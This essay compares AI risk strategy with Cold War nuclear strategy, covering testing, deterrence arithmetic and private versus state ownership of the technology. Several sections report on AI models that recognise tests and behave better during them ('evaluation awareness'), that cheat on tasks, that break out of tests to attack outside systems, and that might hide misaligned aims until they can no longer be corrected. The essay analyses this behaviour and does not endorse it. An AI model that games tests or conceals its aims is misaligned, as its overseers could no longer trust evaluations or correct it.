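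GPT-6 Astra shows how late a developer can learn what it has built. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that on 1 September, more than three weeks later, Astra became the company's first model with a Critical cyber rating. Caution was sensible while OpenAI was unsure, and the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Bravo's designers, by contrast, had committed to a figure before the explosion, so everyone could see that they were wrong.

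A model's abilities can also change faster than analysts can study them. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. The foundation's paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. A strategist of the 1950s could spend years studying the vulnerability of bombers that stayed much the same, but an account written in April 2026 of what AI models could not learn might have been out of date by September.

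Even the figure of 62.7 per cent depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The foundation obtained it with its standard harness. With another, which used features designed by OpenAI for managing what the model keeps in view, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. A bomb's yield depends much less on the equipment around it. Analysts who want to start from the model's abilities, as nuclear strategists started from a bomb's yield, therefore have no single number to use. Neither score measures danger directly, since solving puzzles is different from attacking a power grid.

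### What Hiroshima settled

Klyman and Piliero write that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, "has not yet caused mass deaths", and they describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After August 1945 nobody could seriously doubt that the bomb worked. Brodie could begin *The Absolute Weapon* from that fact, and his critics had to accept it. AI risk strategists have no such agreed starting point, because many of their critics deny that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

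Specialists disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. They answered in 2023, well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, but Cotra and Olson interpret that attack in opposite ways, which suggests that it has not brought agreement.

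A 2022 forecasting tournament complicates the contrast with nuclear weapons. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates. For extinction through nuclear war, the median expert gave 0.55 per cent and the median superforecaster 0.074 per cent. On both subjects, the experts' figure was between seven and eight times the superforecasters'.

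Hiroshima showed that one bomb can destroy a city, but it did not produce agreement about extinction. People who disagree about nuclear extinction accept that the weapons could kill many millions, and they argue about what would happen afterwards to the climate, the food supply and the survivors. The dispute over AI starts much earlier, with whether systems will develop lasting aims of their own and whether people could still stop them if they did. The team that wrote in Scientific American set aside whether an AI would try to exterminate humanity and asked only whether it could. The team judged that doing so would be very hard but could not rule it out.

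Kahn's method of estimating casualties in a nuclear war transfers especially poorly to AI risk. He could calculate the dead from warheads, targets and the damage each explosion would do. His totals were unreliable, but critics could challenge them one input at a time. A writer on AI risk who produced a similar table for loss of control would have to invent most of the inputs. This lack of known inputs does not show that the danger is small, and it is no reason to wait for a disaster before studying it.

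### The physicists of 1939 to 1945

AI risk strategists can reply that the right comparison is with the physicists who worked between 1939 and 1945, before there was any public proof that an atomic bomb would work. In 1941 nobody had seen one, and serious people disagreed about what it might do. The reply is fair as far as timing goes. It shows that a lack of past disasters is a poor reason to dismiss a warning, because the same objection would have applied to Frisch and Peierls's warning in 1940.

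If AI is now where nuclear weapons were in 1941, Bethe and Konopinski are better models for AI writers than Brodie, who started after Hiroshima, or Wohlstetter, who started later still. Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the air, but both accepted that the answer depended on comparing the energy lost with the energy gained. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst possible value, because physics limited how bad it could be. Researchers cannot yet do the same for a runaway AI, because they have not agreed on what drives the danger, perhaps the speed at which a system can improve itself, or on an upper limit for it.

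AI writers who cite the ignition story should also be careful about which side it supports, since the physicist who dismissed the fear was right, though it took a proper calculation to show this. AI is better off in one respect, because outsiders can argue about Astra's rating within days of its publication, even if they cannot inspect everything behind it. The report on ignition stayed classified until 1973, so for decades the public could not check whether scientists had been entitled to take the risk.

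### Nuclear winter as the better comparison

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack prefer a comparison with the 1980s in *Today's AI Threat*, their Stanford essay on AI and nuclear winter, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They object that talk of sudden extinction goes back to the early Cold War and ignores how people later came to understand nuclear danger. They argue that AI threatens the world by disturbing interdependent systems, with uncertain effects that spread from one to the next. According to the text at CISAC, this has already begun, as AI-powered disinformation sows distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation and synthetic media weaken people's shared sense of reality.

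The history of nuclear winter supports part of this. Nobody could have discovered nuclear winter by examining a warhead, because the danger arises when fires darken the sky, the darkness makes crops fail and the crop failures disrupt trade. Most of the people who discovered it had not built the weapons or planned their use. If AI causes harm in a similar way, tests of single models will miss it, however good they become, and the field needs people who study elections, markets and food supplies as well as people who study software.

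Nuclear winter resembles careless use of AI across a whole society more than it resembles loss of control, because an AI system might work around people's attempts to control it in a way that smoke cannot. Even while scientists disagreed about how severe nuclear winter would be, governments could prevent it by not fighting a nuclear war. There is no single act that governments could avoid to prevent harms that build up through millions of ordinary uses of AI.

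## What can be tested before it matters

Nobody has tested the theory of nuclear winter, because the test would be a nuclear war. Most of what nuclear strategists advised on was also untestable. Engineers could measure a bomb's yield or a missile's range, but nobody could test whether a Soviet leader would back down, or how a war would go after the first city burned. AI developers can run many trials cheaply. Critics of the nuclear comparison say these trials are worth less than weapons tests, because a model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. They are partly right, but they are comparing tests of a weapon with tests of how a catastrophe might happen, and nuclear strategists had none of the second kind.

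### A thousand explosions

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 1,054 American tests between July 1945 and September 1992, including 28 joint tests with Britain. Some lists give 1,030 because they leave out 24 of the joint tests, which the department later added to the American total, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The tally counts 2,056 test explosions worldwide.

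Nuclear tests answered narrow questions. Most were done to find out whether a weapon design worked and how to improve it. Others checked that a weapon was safe or measured what an explosion did to military equipment. The official list of tests leaves out Hiroshima and Nagasaki because they were acts of war, but even those bombings provided little evidence about a war between two nuclear powers, since Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

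After the treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, at sea and in space, the United States tested only underground. Engineers could still check a warhead in a shaft in Nevada and fly a missile without one, but they could no longer fire the two together at a target. They had done this on 6 May 1962, when the submarine *Ethan Allen*, submerged in the Pacific, launched a Polaris missile towards Christmas Island. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* reports that the warhead exploded 1,000 miles away at a height of 11,000 feet. The Federation of American Scientists' page *SSBN-608 Ethan Allen-Class FBM Submarines* reports that the shot hit "right in the pickle barrel". *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across 70 years* (Hernandez, 2026) points out that this is still the only American test of an operational ballistic missile with a live warhead.

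One success proves that a weapon can work, but it is very little evidence of how often it will. A missile that failed 94 times in 100 would still have a 6 per cent chance of passing a single test, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the 1962 test could not rule out even that failure rate. Confidence in the Polaris force came from testing its parts separately and from an engineering argument that they would work together.

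### The dispute over missile accuracy

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that people argued for decades about how accurate nuclear missiles were, even though frequent flights without warheads should have made this easy to establish. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about one of his essays, retells the case of Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964. Goldwater had long complained that nobody had tested missiles rigorously, and he made their supposed accuracy a campaign issue. MacKenzie argued that people used such technical arguments to defend political choices; for example, someone who wanted the Air Force to keep buying bombers had a reason to doubt missiles.

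The doubts were also technical. American test missiles typically flew west from California to the Marshall Islands. In a war, missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, where the Earth's gravity pulls on them slightly differently. Engineers thought they understood gravity well enough to correct for this, but sceptics replied that nobody had flown the route. More Pacific flights could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether a Pacific flight was a good enough substitute for an Arctic one.

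MacKenzie also described a "certainty trough". The people who produced the accuracy figures were moderately unsure of them because they knew the weak points. Officials who relied on the figures but had not produced them were the most confident, and opponents of the programme were the least confident. AI evaluations may well produce the same pattern, with ministers and executives who read a one-page summary more confident in the result than the staff who ran the test and know how fragile it is.

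### As many nuclear wars as the general

RAND grew out of a kind of analysis that its practitioners could check. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* describes the physicist Patrick Blackett's work on the British air campaign against German submarines in 1941. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, the depth an average submarine could reach before the aircraft arrived. They usually missed submarines that had dived that far because they could no longer see them. The submarines they could see were still near the surface, so Blackett's group recommended a setting of 25 feet. The results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

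Ten years later, four RAND analysts drew circles of blast and heat over maps of the Soviet Union and calculated that 55 hydrogen bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy its fifty largest cities and kill 35 million people. One of the four, Jim Lipp, made the same kind of calculation for a battlefield in Western Europe, estimated nearly two million deaths, and soon dropped out. Lipp had nothing to check his estimate against, whereas Blackett could change a setting and count submarines.

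The lack of evidence helped civilians be heard. Alain Enthoven, an economist, spent four years at RAND before he joined the Pentagon in 1960. Time's *Defense* called him the "whizziest" of the young analysts around Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, and noted that in their jargon military "experience" often meant emotion. In a well-known story, an Air Force general objected to being lectured on nuclear war by a man in his early thirties. "General," Enthoven replied, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Kahn answered such objections by asking, "How many thermonuclear wars have you fought recently?", according to The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War*.

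The retort undermines the general's authority without giving Enthoven any, since neither man had fought a nuclear war. AI risk strategists can use it against a sceptic who claims that long experience with software shows there is nothing to fear, and the sceptic can use it against them. But it works less well in AI, because an engineer who has trained and tested dozens of models has seen them cheat, break rules and respond to correction. That experience is closer to the feared event than anything the general had seen, even if none of those models could have escaped control for good.

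### RAND's two Cold War Games

RAND's analysts tried to learn about nuclear war through games, since nobody could drop bombs on armies and factories to see what happened. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, quotes the RAND mathematician Olaf Helmer calling war-gaming "a substitute for experimentation". In 1954, Helmer and his colleagues built a Cold War Game in which players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. The rules fixed the results of a hydrogen bomb attack in advance. The victim of a first blow lost 50 per cent of its capital, 30 per cent of its people and 30 per cent of its forces.

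Players in the mathematicians' games repeatedly used nuclear weapons. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged hydrogen bombs in their opening moves, and a fictional Middle Eastern power then occupied both countries. Another round ended in atomic war after about two simulated years.

RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous and made their own game, which they played four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists on each region played its governments, and State Department officers joined the last round. The game had few fixed rules. Referees could disallow a move as unreasonable or leak it to the other side, and a "Committee on Nature" introduced deaths, famines and inventions that no government controlled. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any round. One participant, W. P. Davison, remembered "a sense of crushing responsibility" and noticed that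 people who called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and with them their moral intuitions. That may be right, but the games also differed in many other ways. The social scientists told most teams to act as they thought their governments really would, so a player who believed that real governments would avoid nuclear war had to avoid it too. The outcome therefore partly reflected what the players already assumed. Later games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed the same model. Reid Pauly studied 26 of them from 1958 to 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. The players seldom made moral arguments and worried more about retaliation, reputation and whether the weapons would be useful.

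Two groups in the same building asked roughly the same question and got opposite answers, and no event has shown which design was better. The peace that followed doesn't prove the social scientists right, since it could have had many causes that neither game included. Other war games have been tested by real events. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) looks back at games from the early 1960s whose subject soon became a real war. Nuclear games could be useful for training players and finding problems nobody had thought of, but they could not supply the evidence that Helmer wanted.

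### The argument from the first attempt

Some writers on AI think their field is in a worse position still, because it will get only one chance. The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he wrote of a "first critical try". He and Nate Soares developed it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument runs roughly as follows.

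1. Developers will at some point build an AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If that system is misaligned it will try, and afterwards nobody will be left in a position to correct the mistake.
3. Every earlier test will have involved a system that could not have succeeded, or a setting in which it could not.
4. Good behaviour in those tests is poor evidence of good behaviour once success is possible.
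5. Developers do not understand their systems well enough to make up for the missing evidence by calculation.

So the first system able to overpower humanity has to be safe on the first attempt, and developers have no good reason to expect that it will be. Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries, people would solve the problem as they solve other scientific problems, by failing and trying again.

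Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would not accept the first step. The claim that a misaligned system will try also needs support, because it assumes the system has aims that outlast a task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not clearly have such aims. There may also be no single first system. If several developers reach similar levels within months of each other, and ability grows gradually, it will be hard to say which model made the critical attempt.

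The claim about earlier tests is close to true by definition, since a test in which a system could overpower humanity would be the event itself. Nuclear weapons raised the same difficulty at least once, because no smaller bomb would have given warning if the first one was going to ignite the atmosphere. Physicists dealt with that by calculating an upper limit. Nobody can yet do so for AI, so the last step in the argument is stronger than it may look.

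Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they cannot bring the probe back to repair a valve after launch. Their opponents can reply that probes do sometimes work the first time, because engineers know the physics of the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that AI developers have no such knowledge of what they build.

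### What weaker systems can teach

Most of the disagreement is about whether developers can learn much about stronger systems from tests on weaker ones. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people have to get the critical attempt right, but denied that they would have to learn everything on that attempt. He argued that weaker systems will lie, cheat and seek power in ways that researchers can study, and that researchers can discard a method that fails on those systems before anything depends on it.

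Events in the summer of 2026 gave this reply some support. After agents broke out of tests at OpenAI and AISI, both organisations learned things they could act on, such as the danger of leaving a test connected to the live internet. The damage was real but small compared with the catastrophe in question. Nuclear strategists had no comparable small failure to learn from. The Cuban Missile Crisis was a near miss, and two nuclear powers have never fought even a small nuclear war.

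One objection is that these lessons may stop applying when they are most needed. A weak system with bad aims may reveal them because it has little to lose or doesn't know to hide them, and its developers then correct it. A stronger system with the same aims does better by behaving well until correction is no longer possible, so visible failures could stop while their cause remains. Correction can contribute to this. Suppose developers catch a model deceiving them in one test out of ten and train it until they catch it in none. The test results would be the same whether the training had removed the deception or taught the model to deceive only where they don't look.

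Christiano is right that a failure found early is informative, and the first-attempt argument doesn't change that. The rejoinder is strongest when tests don't find failures. If a series of models misbehaves less and less in tests, this could mean that the methods work or that the models are getting better at recognising tests.

### What a bomb cannot do

A bomb's yield does not depend on whether the explosion is a test. Castle Bravo's yield surprised its designers, but a second bomb of the same design would have had the same yield over a city. The warhead itself cannot distort a test, although the people around it can, for instance by giving the missile they are about to fire more care than the ones they leave in their silos.

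Even software without intelligence can detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize the conditions of an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Someone had to write that rule, but a language model can learn to recognize the signs of a test without being programmed to, because it learns from a large body of text that includes writing about AI testing. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

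*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, September 2025) gives the clearest measurement of how models behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across their tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and during one training run the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Covert actions became less common when the researchers added these remarks to the reasoning and more common when they removed them. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model recognising the test, though the researchers could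 not say exactly how much.

By 2026 the problem had begun to stop evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, records that Apollo looked at early versions of the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour but a great deal of evaluation awareness. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large panel of experts and published the same month, also found that models were telling tests from real use more often than before.

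A model that recognises a test can appear either safer or more dangerous than it would be in a situation it took for real. For example, it may attack a target more freely if it believes the target is part of an exercise, as AISI's agent may have done.

Testers do have one remedy with no nuclear counterpart. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found patterns inside the model associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. The method is promising, but it works only as far as researchers can find the right patterns, and they can't be sure they have found them all.

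### How to count a cheat

Cheating creates a related problem for tests of ability. METR, whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In a June 2026 post, METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

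How testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of ten-hour tasks, solving 45 honestly, failing 30 and cheating in 25. It scores 70 per cent if the tester counts cheating as success, 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, and 60 per cent (45 out of 75) if the tester excludes those attempts. Counting cheating as failure puts ten-hour tasks beyond the model's horizon, while the other two methods put them within it.

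Each method has some merit. A model that found a loophole has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But it might have done the work if the loophole had been closed, and if the worry is what a model could do to a bank, finding a way around the rules may be the ability in question. Weapons testers also disagreed about what a test meant, but they did not have to decide whether a bomb had reached its yield by exploiting a loophole in the test.

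### Three hundred clean tests

Some arithmetic can show how much evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from testing. Suppose a model goes through 300 tests and misbehaves in none of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of 300 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 per cent this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. That is less than one in twenty, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

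Now suppose that the model recognises 90 per cent of the 300 tests and behaves well in those because it recognises them. It would pass them however it behaved elsewhere, so only the other 30 give any information about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. If it failed 10 per cent of the time in such cases, the chance of 30 clean results would be 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. The same perfect score on 300 tests therefore rules out only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent, which is ten times the earlier bound.

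| Share of 300 tests recognised | Tests that count | Failure rate that a clean record rules out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | above 1.0% |
| 2% | 294 | above 1.0% |
| 20.6% | 238 | above 1.3% |
| 90% | 30 | above 9.5% |
| 99% | 3 | above 63% |

At the rates that Schoen and colleagues reported, the loss is slight, since going from 2 to 20.6 per cent moves the bound only from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. But those rates count only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true share may be higher, and the tester does not know which row of the table applies. Most of the loss comes near the top of the range.

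The calculation also makes two other favourable assumptions. It treats the tests as independent, though 300 variations on one scenario may provide little more evidence than a few different scenarios. It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, the point on which the missile engineers and their critics could not agree. Even if both assumptions hold, a bound of 1 per cent is weak protection when a single failure could be disastrous. Showing by this method that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure, none of which the model recognised as a test.

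Adding more tests of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, a tester needs 3,000 to get back to a bound of 1 per cent. Raising the number of tests the model fails to recognise from 30 to 60 out of 300 helps exactly as much as doubling the whole set, and may be cheaper.

### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear deterrence. The United States has faced a nuclear-armed government in Moscow since August 1949. If each of the 77 years since then had carried the same independent risk of nuclear war, the absence of such a war would put that risk below about 3.8 per cent a year, with 95 per cent confidence. At 3.8 per cent a year, war becomes more likely than not within 18 years, so the record can't rule out a level of risk that few people would accept. The assumption of equal risk each year is also a bad one,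 since 1962 was plainly more dangerous than 1972. Better evidence about deterrence has to come from the details of particular crises.

Deterrence theory was less testable than most claims about AI safety. Its subject was a whole war, which strategists could not stage, scale down or repeat, so Wohlstetter's claims about Soviet behaviour never faced an experimental test. AISI could repeat its hacking challenge as often as it liked and count the runs in which agents attacked strangers. Tests like this can quickly and publicly refute a claim that a certain kind of training prevents such attacks, and the claim's supporters then have to explain why it failed.

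In another respect the strategists had the advantage, because they could trust their component tests. Once a warhead design had worked in Nevada, they could assume it would work elsewhere and reason from its yield to the consequences. An AI safety researcher cannot rely on a clean test in this way, because the system may have behaved well only because it was being tested. The nuclear habit of building a theory of the whole on well-tested parts therefore does not transfer to AI. AI safety researchers do still have to argue about an event that no test has reached, as Kahn and Enthoven did for a living, and the best anyone could offer in reply to those two was a better argument.

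## Private companies and a commercial technology in place of a state weapons programme

Enthoven at least knew whom he had to persuade. He worked for the Defense Secretary, who could ask the president and Congress for more submarines and fewer bombers. AI risk strategists often have no such client, because private companies build the most capable models and the government does not own them. The argument that this undermines their advisory role has three steps:

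1. Nuclear strategists advised a government that owned the weapons and could adopt a doctrine for them.
2. Companies build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, for profit and for many uses.
3. Advice on AI therefore has no single addressee who can carry it out.

### Who owned the bomb

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, as the sole owner of the country's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The commission also owned the plants that produced this material, except for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons. Information about how to make the weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government, and anyone who passed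 it on intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress loosened these rules once the technology had a commercial use. From 1954 companies could own reactors under licence, though the government owned the fuel until 1964. The state could let companies own reactors and keep weapons to itself because the two need different material. Most power reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, while bomb designers want about 90 per cent.

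Even so, private organisations did most of the work. When the commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it had about 4,000 government workers and nearly 38,000 contractor employees. The University of California ran Los Alamos. The chemical company Du Pont had built and run the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar, and it left soon after the war. General Electric replaced it under a deal that also gave the company a government-funded laboratory for atomic power. RAND began as a project inside Douglas Aircraft. Contractors could negotiate or leave, as Du Pont did, but none of them owned any plutonium or could sell a bomb to another customer.

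The armed services were harder to manage. In 1949 admirals publicly attacked the Air Force's B-36 bomber after the Defense Secretary cancelled their new aircraft carrier. Ten years later, many naval officers argued that a modest number of submarine missiles aimed at cities would deter Moscow. The Air Force wanted to target Soviet forces as well, which required far more weapons. The services had separate war plans that assigned several bombs to the same targets, until the Pentagon set up a joint staff in 1960 to write a single plan. RAND's strategists depended on Air Force funding and often had to persuade one service before they could reach the government as a whole. Wohlstetter, for example, gave about ninety briefings on his RAND study of bomber bases.

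Some commanders had their own doctrines. In 1957 Robert Sprague, who was reviewing American defences for President Eisenhower, asked General Curtis LeMay how his bombers would survive a surprise attack. By Sprague's later account, LeMay said he would see the Soviet Union preparing to attack and would strike first. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his own policy.

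In 1957 Eisenhower also authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the president, and he approved detailed instructions two years later. This made retaliation more certain, since destroying Washington would not prevent it, but it also meant that a general who lost contact with the president might start a nuclear war. Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific from 1959, later wrote that commanders there had passed the authority further down the chain of command.

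The first premise is therefore right that the state owned the weapons, but it overstates how much the state controlled them. A president could approve a doctrine and still fail to get it into the war plans, as the long neglect of fire damage shows. But a president could also withdraw the authority he had delegated, and the commission could replace a contractor. Everyone who handled the weapons got their powers from the state, whereas an AI company can train and sell a model without any delegation from the government.

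### Why AI is in private hands

Companies own the leading models mainly because so many people will pay to use them. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 firms worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. AI is a general-purpose technology, which means that people can use it across the whole economy, like electricity. A bank may use a model to write emails, and an army may use the same model to plan raids. Nuclear technology never spread so widely, and according to AI Frontiers it supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy.

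The state cannot keep the dangerous part of AI and license the rest, as Congress did with nuclear technology in 1954. Klyman and Piliero point out that no separate "mode" divides peaceful systems from harmful ones. A model that helps chemists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. In *AI Am Become Death*, an essay against the nuclear comparison, Siegler writes that nobody can name a good use for an atomic bomb, while even the people who fear AI most accept that it has some good uses.

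AI's strategic value also grows by degrees. AI Frontiers contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. A government with enough warheads to retaliate could decide it needed no more, and Brodie's successors argued about how many were enough. AI developers have no comparable stopping point, because a slightly better model draws customers away from a slightly worse one. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence might change this by giving its builder a lasting lead, but considers the idea unproven.

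Restraint is expensive when AI is a commercial product. A company that holds back a model loses income, whereas a country that cancelled a bomber saved money, though perhaps at some loss of security. The company's customers also lose the model's benefits, so the opponents of restraint in AI include people with no interest in weapons, such as patients waiting for a drug. Sales can also encourage caution, because few businesses want software that attacks third parties, but that pressure works only on faults that customers can see.

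### Chips, plutonium and copies

Governments that do not own the technology might still control it by restricting something it needs, which is how nuclear export controls work. AI Frontiers describes these controls as a cartel, which succeeds only while its members control a material that others can't get elsewhere. Advanced chips look like a promising equivalent because their supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia dominates chip design, and TSMC makes the most advanced chips with machines it can get only from the Dutch company ASML.

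AI Frontiers doubts that this will last. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have, whereas a country can't build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, however good its design. On this view, export controls gain time, and governments have to decide how to use it. The argument that control won't be permanent is persuasive, but a delay of a few years could matter a great deal if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

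A larger difference is that a trained model can be copied without repeating the training. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and a second bomb needed another six. A developer needs its largest stock of chips once, to train the model, which is then stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, a trillion weights would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

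A stolen AI model could be used sooner than a stolen bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet engineers still had to build a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, and they didn't test their copy until 1949. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the finished model and would need only enough chips to run it. The supply of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run, but it wouldn't prevent use of the model the way the shortage of plutonium prevented immediate use of the bomb design.

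Some AI developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can get them without stealing them. Klyman and Piliero note that models about one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove the safeguards with a little further training. A state that gave away a nuclear weapon would arm only one recipient, because the weapon can't be copied like a file. A government that nationalised every AI company would own their future models but have no control over those already on other people's computers.

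### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The second premise had its hardest test in 2026, when Anthropic refused terms set by the American military. The company let the Pentagon use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

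In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson argues that Anthropic should have expected this. International law is only as strong as whoever can enforce it, and nuclear weapons matter because they change what even the United States dares to do, which is why it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. Amodei had himself compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that decides how the military may use it is building a rival centre of power, which no government will tolerate. He concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

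His argument is a prediction about power and does not depend on whether Anthropic's limits were wise. It does depend on AI being a match for the US military, which he admits today's models obviously are not yet. Siegler argues that anyone who takes the nuclear analogy literally should want the government to take over production, which nobody serious proposes.

The dispute was new because Claude's limits come from the supplier and restrain the customer. A thought experiment from the investment firm a16z illustrates this by imagining a private company that supplies the government with atomic bombs. Each bomb has a switch that disarms it over cities, and the company keeps an arsenal of its own on which it can turn the switch off. The locks on real nuclear weapons restrain the owner's own officers. From the early 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with permissive action links,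 which require a code before anyone can arm the weapon, and higher authorities kept the codes.

Courts have since ruled differently on the Pentagon's two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the designations rest on different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the same risk from "any person", so the appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency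 and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought the law in the Washington case also requires malicious intent.

The case is still open. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

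So far neither of Ben Thompson's alternatives has come about. Anthropic has not submitted, and the government has neither destroyed it nor removed Amodei. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does not bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government. The Pentagon had threatened to make Anthropic remove Claude's limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, but it settled for buying from someone else.

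The steel industry is a closer precedent for AI than plutonium production. Truman's government owned every atomic bomb in the country, but when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure. If models become as dangerous as Amodei expects, Congress might pass an AI counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which would make Ben Thompson's prediction much more plausible.

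### Pledges and pauses

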